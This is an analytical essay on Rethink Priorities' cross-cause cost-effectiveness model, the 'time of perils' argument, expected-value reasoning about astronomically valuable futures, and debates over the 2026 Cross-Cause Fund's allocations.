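If the argument needed all 18 premises and they were independent, its probability would be 0.00038% with a 50% credence in each premise, or 0.56% with a 75% credence in each. Bernard offers these figures as illustrations and warns that they should mean little to the reader.

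Some of the premises tend to be true or false together. For example, an AI that can end the danger from engineered pandemics can probably also stop a hostile AI. If each of the five premises under the second claim has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is 3% when they are independent and 50% when they are always true or false together.

The argument also doesn't need all of these premises. MichaelStJules pointed out in the comments that the other risks could be negligible, as long as they don't kill everyone before aligned AI arrives, and Bernard agreed. When Michael Plant asked which premises were least plausible, Bernard replied that the argument needs only the four broad claims. If each of those is given a 50% chance, their product is about 6%, roughly 16,000 times the figure for 18 premises. Neither number can be very reliable if it depends so heavily on how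 one divides up the argument. A claim that combines five premises deserves less credence than any one of them, but how much less depends on correlations that nobody has measured.

Bernard told Plant that he was least sure of the second claim, especially that AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost forever. He thought the least plausible premise in that group was that there are no unknown dangers. He also wanted to see versions of the argument that don't rely on AI. According to Bernard, Thorstad had considered two such versions, one based on space settlement and the other on the idea that risk rises and then falls as societies develop, and found neither strong enough.

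Since Bernard wrote in October 2023, AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks on their own have become commercial products, so the first two premises now look much more plausible. His remark that public models showed little evidence of seeking power describes the models of that time. The second claim has not been tested in a comparable way, because no AI has yet been in a position to end the other existential risks or keep them from returning.

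### A future worth 10⁷⁰ lives

A low credence that the danger will pass may not matter if the future at stake is valuable enough. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post about the CCM, who thought the tool's defaults undervalued the future, wrote that surviving the time of perils wins "the equivalent of 10^70 happy human lives".

Grilo answered that this number relies on an extreme, unstated assumption. Today's population amounts to about 10¹⁰ lives per century, so reaching 10⁷⁰ lives would take 10⁶⁰ centuries. For humanity to last that long on average, the long-run risk would have to be about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. Superforecasters in a tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. With a larger population of 10⁶⁰ lives per century, a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ per century would be low enough. Grilo objected that humanity would need a long safe period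 to become so numerous. That is true, but the period could be far shorter than 10⁶⁰ centuries.

The first commenter replied with "high credence in basically zero x-risk" once the danger is over, adding that even a fairly low credence would be enough because most of the value comes from the safest worlds. This is arithmetically correct. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the long-run risk is 1% per century and a 1% chance that it is 10⁻⁶⁰. The average risk is then about 1%, and a constant risk at that level would give an average future of about a hundred centuries. But the average across the two cases is about 10⁵⁸ centuries, because the safe case contributes almost all of the total. Forecasts of 1% or 6% for this century are compatible with a small chance of near-perfect safety later.

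Grilo then questioned the small chance itself, arguing that people are bad at telling unlikely things from astronomically unlikely ones and so give futures of 10⁵⁰ and 10⁷⁰ lives similar probabilities. If the size of the future followed a power law with a tail index of 1, the probability density at 10⁷⁰ would be 10⁻⁴⁰ times the density at 10⁵⁰.

This comparison overstates the case, because density is probability per unit of size, and the range of sizes around 10⁷⁰ is 10²⁰ times as wide as the range around 10⁵⁰. A future of roughly 10⁷⁰ lives would be 10²⁰ times less likely than one of roughly 10⁵⁰, but also 10²⁰ times as valuable, so the two would add equally to the expected value. With a higher index, the largest futures would soon add little to the expected value, and with a lower one they would dominate it. Nobody has evidence for choosing the index, and Grilo admitted that any choice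 of distribution is somewhat arbitrary.

Grilo still thought the expected future was astronomically large, at least 10¹⁵ lives, and mainly doubted that people could easily increase it. Another participant answered that a risk concentrated in the next few centuries should be comparatively easy to reduce. Grilo replied that faster change also makes the results of any action harder to predict.

### Should one act on small chances of vast value?

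Bernard thinks that anyone who relies only on the AI version of the time of perils must be willing to let probabilities below 1% drive their decisions. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell sees no problem with that. He argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He objects that anyone can invent a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a future in which everyone has to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that scenario a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The version of the time of perils that makes reducing existential risk vastly valuable combines several strong claims: a risk of 10% to 20% this century, a fall in risk of four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and no relapse for a million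 years or more. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵.

Yetter-Chappell replied that the carols are far less credible than the time of perils, and that the 1% only illustrated how expected value works. In an earlier paper, Thorstad had called the arguments for the hypothesis inconclusive, but inconclusive arguments can still leave it probable enough to matter. That correction is fair, though it doesn't establish how probable the hypothesis is.

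In the worked example, the gain depends heavily on p, the probability that the floor is 10⁻⁸ a year rather than 10⁻⁴. Halving the risk for five years gains about 4,520 years if p is 1%, compared with 45 if p is zero. If p is 0.00038%, Bernard's figure for 18 premises at 50%, the gain is about 47 years. But 0.00038% of 10⁷⁰ lives is still about 4 × 10⁶⁴. To keep a payoff that large from dominating the calculation, one has to defend a probability many orders of magnitude smaller or give up maximising expected value.

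Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold. Thorstad mentions proposed thresholds of about 10⁻⁵ from the Marquis de Condorcet, 10⁻⁶ from Borel and 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ from Bradley Monton. A project that cuts the risk by 0.01% for five years has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction. Given a 1% credence in lasting safety, its chance of securing a very long future is about 10⁻⁸, which is below Condorcet's and Borel's thresholds but above Monton's.

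Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill, two defenders of longtermism, consider what society can do as a whole, and suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. They point out that nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, although the risk of dying is only about one in a million. Thorstad answers that if people appeal to a small chance to get past objections about the time of perils, and do so again for objections about decision theory and about duties to people alive now, those chances multiply, and the combined probability may fall below even Monton's threshold.

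Accident statistics support wearing seat belts, but no comparable data support the 1% credence in lasting safety. If 1% is about right, the case for acting is no stranger than the case for many ordinary precautions, at least for society as a whole. If the true figure is closer to 10⁻¹⁵, the case depends on basing spending decisions on almost impossible futures, and it is reasonable to refuse to do that.

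## The size of the future and the fairness of the comparison

A long future is worth more if the value of each year grows over time. Muñoz Morán combined four risk trajectories with five value trajectories to make twenty scenarios. The value of a year can stay constant, grow linearly, quadratically or cubically with time, or follow a logistic curve, which is exponential growth that levels off at a cap. The cubic trajectory represents expansion into space at a steady speed, as in the CCM.

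Under a time of perils, Rethink Priorities reports, the same cut in risk is worth 11 million times as much with cubic growth as with constant value. To see where such a number comes from, suppose that year t is worth (t/100)ⁿ times as much as a year now. With n = 3, a year is worth a thousand times today's value by year 1,000 and a million times by year 10,000. If the danger has passed and the yearly risk is r from then on, the expected total is about

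n! / (100ⁿ × rⁿ⁺¹),

which is n!/(100r)ⁿ times the total for constant value. At a floor of 0.01% a year, that ratio is 100 for linear growth, 20,000 for quadratic and 6 million for cubic. (Muñoz Morán's table of results also implies about 6 million for projects that last up to fifty years, so the published 11 million looks nearly twice too high. The argument doesn't depend on it.) With cubic growth, the three days of present value that a project gains by cutting the risk by 0.01% for five years become about 55,000 years.

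The disputed long-run risk floor also matters more if value grows over time. Lowering the floor tenfold multiplies the gain by ten if value stays constant and by ten thousand if it grows cubically.

Malde concluded in his review that only cubic and logistic growth make risk reduction astronomically valuable, and noted that the series never examined how likely such growth is. The series also assumed that every future year is good. When a commenter asked about this, Muñoz Morán agreed that it wasn't certain and listed negative value as something to investigate. If life in the future were bad on balance, cubic growth would magnify the harm of surviving.

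### A count that stops in 3023

The CCM's results depend heavily on the speed of expansion and the time until extinction. But its default settings stop the count in the year 3023 and keep the population within Earth's capacity. The settings for expansion appear only when the user moves the cutoff much further out.

How much expected value is left out by stopping there depends on the value trajectory. With the risks from Muñoz Morán's worked example and no other time limit, the first thousand years contain about a tenth of the expected value if value is constant, and about one part in 260,000 if it grows with the cube of time.

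A commenter whom the team addressed as Michael said that a thousand years seemed extremely short for anyone who takes longtermism seriously, but several times too long for the "common-sense" case for reducing risk, which relies on people alive now and their near descendants. The team replied that it had been divided and that the number was a compromise. It agreed that a shorter default might suit the common-sense case better, and thought it could pick either perspective and stick with it. That would have been better, because the compromise fits neither perspective.

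The critic who valued survival at 10⁷⁰ lives thought the defaults dramatically undervalued what advanced technology could do with the universe's resources, such as sending out probes at nearly the speed of light and taking stars apart for energy. The critic estimated that sources other than biological humans account for more than 10²⁰ times as much value as biological humans do. The team accepted that the CCM underestimates the far future but thought it more flexible than the critic suggested. Users can set the speed of expansion near that of light, count every brown dwarf as habitable and enter a quintillion minds per star. However, the population can only grow cubically or stay static, and the model ignores the eventual end of the universe. It also assumes that future beings fare as well as people do now, though users can enter a larger population to stand in for happier or faster minds.

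A third commenter had found it difficult to enter very large populations. The team said it had decided at the last minute to use population per star to represent digital people, and doubted that stars would be the limiting factor. It added that none of this affected the tool's main purpose. Whether to fund work with an enormous expected return depends on the donor's attitude to long odds, and a still larger return doesn't change that attitude.

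That is a reasonable answer for a donor choosing between causes. It is less convincing for Rethink Priorities, which planned to use the CCM to assess its own potential research projects. The first critic worried that the model would undervalue long-term work in those assessments.

### Defaults that the team disowns

One user warned that most people would use the defaults, particularly the people the team most wanted to influence. The team agreed that this was a fair concern. It had wanted to provide fairly authoritative numbers, but its members couldn't agree on them, so it chose middle-of-the-road values and told users not to trust them. Rethink Priorities had earlier planned to survey key stakeholders about the inputs. In the thread, the team suggested offering several sets of defaults, each reflecting what a different part of the community believes. Unlike a single set with a disclaimer,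 this would have shown newcomers how much people disagree.

The defaults made the $8 billion AI megaproject more likely to fail than a small AI project, which looked odd because one would expect more money to raise the chances of both success and backfire. The team agreed and said it would probably revise the templates. But it defended the megaproject's low chance of success, arguing that money may not solve alignment if the problem is very hard, and that others will solve it anyway if it is easy. Even if the problem is just hard enough for the project to make the difference, companies and governments would still need to adopt the solution.

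Preventing natural disasters also scored about as well as AI safety, although natural extinction risk is tiny by comparison. This is because the model also counts catastrophes that kill many people but leave survivors. With a horizon of a thousand years, these account for much of the value of work on natural disasters and pandemics, and the default results for these causes mostly reflect protection against them. One user discovered this by accident after setting expansion to 90% of the speed of light and the length of the future to 100 million years. The small biosecurity project still never averted more than about 1,000 DALYs per $1,000, because it did not avert an extinction in any of the sampled runs. When the team raised the chance of extinction, the results became very large.

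The team suggested that a user who expects aligned superintelligence within a century can approximate its effect on risk by setting later risks very low and treating a project as slightly raising the chance of reaching that point. Changes in the quality of the long-run future seemed "potentially hugely significant" to the team, but too hard to model with any confidence. Such changes would include the permanent dictatorships that the CCM leaves out.

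### Long-run effects on one side only

The CCM adds up value year by year only for risk work, so extending the cutoff past 3023 raises the scores of risk projects but doesn't change those of health and animal projects. As one commenter pointed out, making the assumptions about risk work less conservative makes the comparison less fair.

Health and animal projects probably do have later effects. A commenter cited an estimate that each dollar given in cash to poor households produces $2.50 of extra output in their community, and this might put the local economy on a higher growth path. Campaigns for hens might widen people's moral concern. The team replied that it had counted the kind of value traditionally claimed for each cause, and that side effects would add so much noise that choosing which to include might determine the result. Users of the model can at least set how long a welfare policy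 lasts and how many companies go back on it.

Noise is a good reason to be cautious about any one estimate. It doesn't justify counting distant effects on only one side of the comparison, since the far-future value of risk work is about as uncertain as anything in the model.

A calculation by Carl Shulman, quoted in a comment in the thread, suggests how large the missing effects might be. It concerns saving a drowning child 10,000 years ago, when about 7 million people were alive. Twenty more years of life for the child would have raised the world's population, and perhaps its progress, by about one part in 10 million for those years. History would then have reached today's level 1/500,000 of a year sooner. With 7 billion people alive at that point, this is worth about 14,000 life-years, or 700 times the child's own twenty.

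Another commenter objected that speeding up progress hardly matters in the long run, because a year's delay loses only about one ten-billionth of the future's value. The objection is sound, but it also makes it possible to compare both causes on the same scale. Suppose that saving a life today adds one eight-billionth to the population for fifty years and speeds up progress in proportion. That brings the future forward by about 6 × 10⁻⁹ years and so adds about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ of its value. Davis, in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series*, puts the cost of saving a life with malaria nets at $3,000 to $5,000, so the gain is about 10⁻²² of the future's value per dollar.

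The median estimate Grilo collected was that risk work cuts extinction risk by about 2 × 10⁻¹³ per dollar. If such a cut raises the future's value by the same fraction, as is usually assumed but Grilo rejects, risk work comes out ahead by a factor of nearly two billion. That lead is still huge, but it is far below 10²⁰ and does not depend on the size of the future. The critic who had complained of the 10²⁰-fold undervaluation also conceded that the true ratio between the causes was much smaller, mostly because of long-term effects that the CCM leaves out.

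Faster progress may not be the most important of those effects. Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, give equal weight to present and future people and use standard models of population change. In those models, some other interventions have lasting benefits and are at least as cost-effective as reducing extinction risk. How far this applies to a civilisation that expands through space depends on whether its population would change in the same way.

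### Counting only the next few generations

Stopping the count early for every cause avoids most of this trouble. Laura Duffy, a member of the team, did this in another part of the CURVE sequence. She counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years, roughly until the deaths of her generation's grandchildren or great-great-grandchildren. She assumed that population and quality of life would stay near present levels or rise slightly.

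Duffy invented twelve ways in which a $100 million risk project might turn out, varying its chance of having any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the relative size of a backfire, and the reduction in risk if it succeeds. She measured that reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per $1 billion. Six of the twelve show the range:

| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance an effect is good | Reduction if successful, basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
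|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 188 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 806 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 844 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 67,125 |

On the same scale, malaria nets avert 19 DALYs. Cage-free hen campaigns avert 1,132 with moral weights close to Rethink Priorities' own, and 73 if a hen's capacity for welfare is only 1% to 4% of a human's. Duffy considered the last scenario implausible, and treated two causes as competitive if their estimates were within a factor of ten.

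In most scenarios, reducing existential risk by one expected basis point per $1 billion is worth nearly 120 DALYs per $1,000, about the value obtained by assuming that 8 billion people would otherwise lose 150 years each. Risk work therefore overtakes malaria nets at about a sixth of a basis point per $1 billion. To overtake the hen campaigns, it must achieve nearly ten basis points with the higher moral weights, or about 0.6 with the lower ones. One user estimates that the CCM's AI megaproject cuts risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion. If that means percentage points, the project would achieve between 3 and 7.5 basis points per $1 billion. Risk work can therefore do well against global health even without a vast future, but how it compares with animal welfare depends mostly on how much a hen's suffering counts.

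Several of Duffy's assumptions favour risk work. She assumed that every project does good on average, that a backfire does no more harm than a success does good, and that $100 million has a fairly high chance of making some difference. Her figure of 150 lost years also suggests that she counted nearly the whole period as lost no matter when the catastrophe happened, and she listed the timing of risk reductions among the things she hadn't modelled. Attitudes to risk also matter, since even a slight aversion to making things worse makes every project with a 45% chance of backfiring worse than doing nothing.

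Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* had similarly found that work to reduce existential risk is about as cost-effective as near-term causes when only people alive now count. The common-sense case can therefore support some spending on existential risk, but not putting it ahead of everything else.

### Quality as well as length

In March 2025 the team proposed a broader model in which a project could change the risk trajectory, the value trajectory or both. They wanted to compare, for example, $100 million spent on reducing AI risk with $100 million spent on better global coordination. Reducing risk can conflict with improving the value of the future. A world dictatorship, for instance, might help humanity survive the next few decades while undermining everything that makes survival worthwhile.

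If expected value is the chance of surviving multiplied by the value of what follows, making the future 1% better is worth as much as making survival 1% more likely, for example by raising its chance from 80% to 80.8%. It is harder to find out what would improve the future and for how long. One commenter asked how anybody could choose such inputs when it is hard to predict even a few decades ahead. The proposal included none, only a promise to show which inputs mattered most.

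On 20 May 2026, Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among eight grantmaking funds in the three areas. It also released the Donor Compass, a short quiz that runs the same model on the user's own answers. Rethink Priorities scores each fund on a grid of six time periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and eight attitudes to risk. Each worldview has a weight between 0 and 1 for every period. The default split combines 14 worldviews, so donors don't have to choose a single time horizon.

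The last period, which covers effects after 500 years, matters most. Duffy confirmed in the comments that giving it any weight meaningfully above zero produces very large scores for the catastrophic-risk funds. The size of those scores again depends on the value trajectory. In Muñoz Morán's example with no time limit, a weight of 1% on everything after year 500 raises the total by about a fifth if value is constant. With cubic growth, the later period outweighs the first 500 years by about 40,000 to one even at that weight. Someone with a very risk-averse worldview may instead avoid a fund that has some chance of raising the risk, because a mistake would do so much harm.

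Duffy also explained that the estimates for these funds assume a time of perils and count the later centuries that even a temporary cut in risk makes more likely. She called this assumption a weakness, since risk might stay flat or keep returning. The team had chosen it partly to keep the calculation tractable and partly because people in the field would consider it a fair picture. Five worldviews, which together hold 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away.

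She also wanted a discount that grew with distance, so that the model would treat year 501 differently from year one million. The fund's current method partly does this. For each worldview, Rethink Priorities can reduce a period's effects by one factor because they may fade and by another because nobody may be able to tell whether they are good or bad. But everything after year 500 still gets a single pair of factors.

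### What the fund pays for, and what critics said

Commenters on the launch post put animal welfare's share of the money at 46% and AI safety's at about a third. One of them, Margaritaville, wrote in August that animals were getting 2.5 times as much as human welfare, which would leave global health with about 18%. Margaritaville thought animals were getting too much, and that AI safety's share was a lot to stake on a risk so uncertain. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* page says that the split among the catastrophic-risk funds deserves less confidence than the rest, because it depends on how much of the total risk comes from each source. The first round of grants, which Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* announcement describes, came to more than $700,000.

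Chris Leong doubted that so much should go to ordinary animal welfare work when AI might soon make it irrelevant. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, answered that the model already cuts the value of everything except AI safety by 40% for this reason. He based that number on his own judgement and on informally asking several people, including some at AI companies. Raising it to 90% hardly increases the allocation to AI safety, because returns diminish as a fund grows and projects that are unlikely to succeed still rate poorly under cautious worldviews. It also lowers the total allocated to catastrophic risks, since the cut applies to work on pandemics and nuclear weapons.

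NickLaing worried that half the research team had been strong advocates for animals and that nobody seemed to have a special interest in global health. Davis replied that those researchers were not the main contributors, that the project lead had started out in global health, and that critics could inspect every input and say which ones were wrong. Open inputs make it easier to find bias in the model's numbers, but they help less in finding bias in what the model leaves out.

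The argument about defaults also came up again when Grilo noted that the quiz lets users say either that only humans matter or that a shrimp's welfare range (how good or bad its life can be) is at least 0.1% of a human's after allowing for the chance that it isn't sentient, with nothing in between. Davis pointed to the advanced mode, which accepts any weight, but another commenter under Rethink Priorities' launch post complained that this mode wasn't explained well enough.

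Grilo's main objection was that the fund counts effects more than 500 years away but ignores effects on animals in the soil. Hens kept in different conditions need different amounts of feed, so a welfare campaign changes how much land farmers use and how many ants and termites live there. Grilo thought the effect on those insects, for better or worse, could be larger than the effect on the hens. NickLaing would have left out both the insects and the distant future. Duffy defended including one and not the other by saying that researchers already have frameworks for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, whereas nobody knows even whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad.

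That is a fair reason for leaving insects out of a first version. But agreeing that extinction would be bad doesn't establish that a particular grant makes it less likely, and Duffy's scenarios included projects with a 45% chance of making it more likely. Davis said the model should eventually include indirect effects, in a way that doesn't favor or disadvantage causes based on how much data they have. For now, when a donor gives weight to later centuries, almost all of that weight goes to the catastrophic-risk funds.
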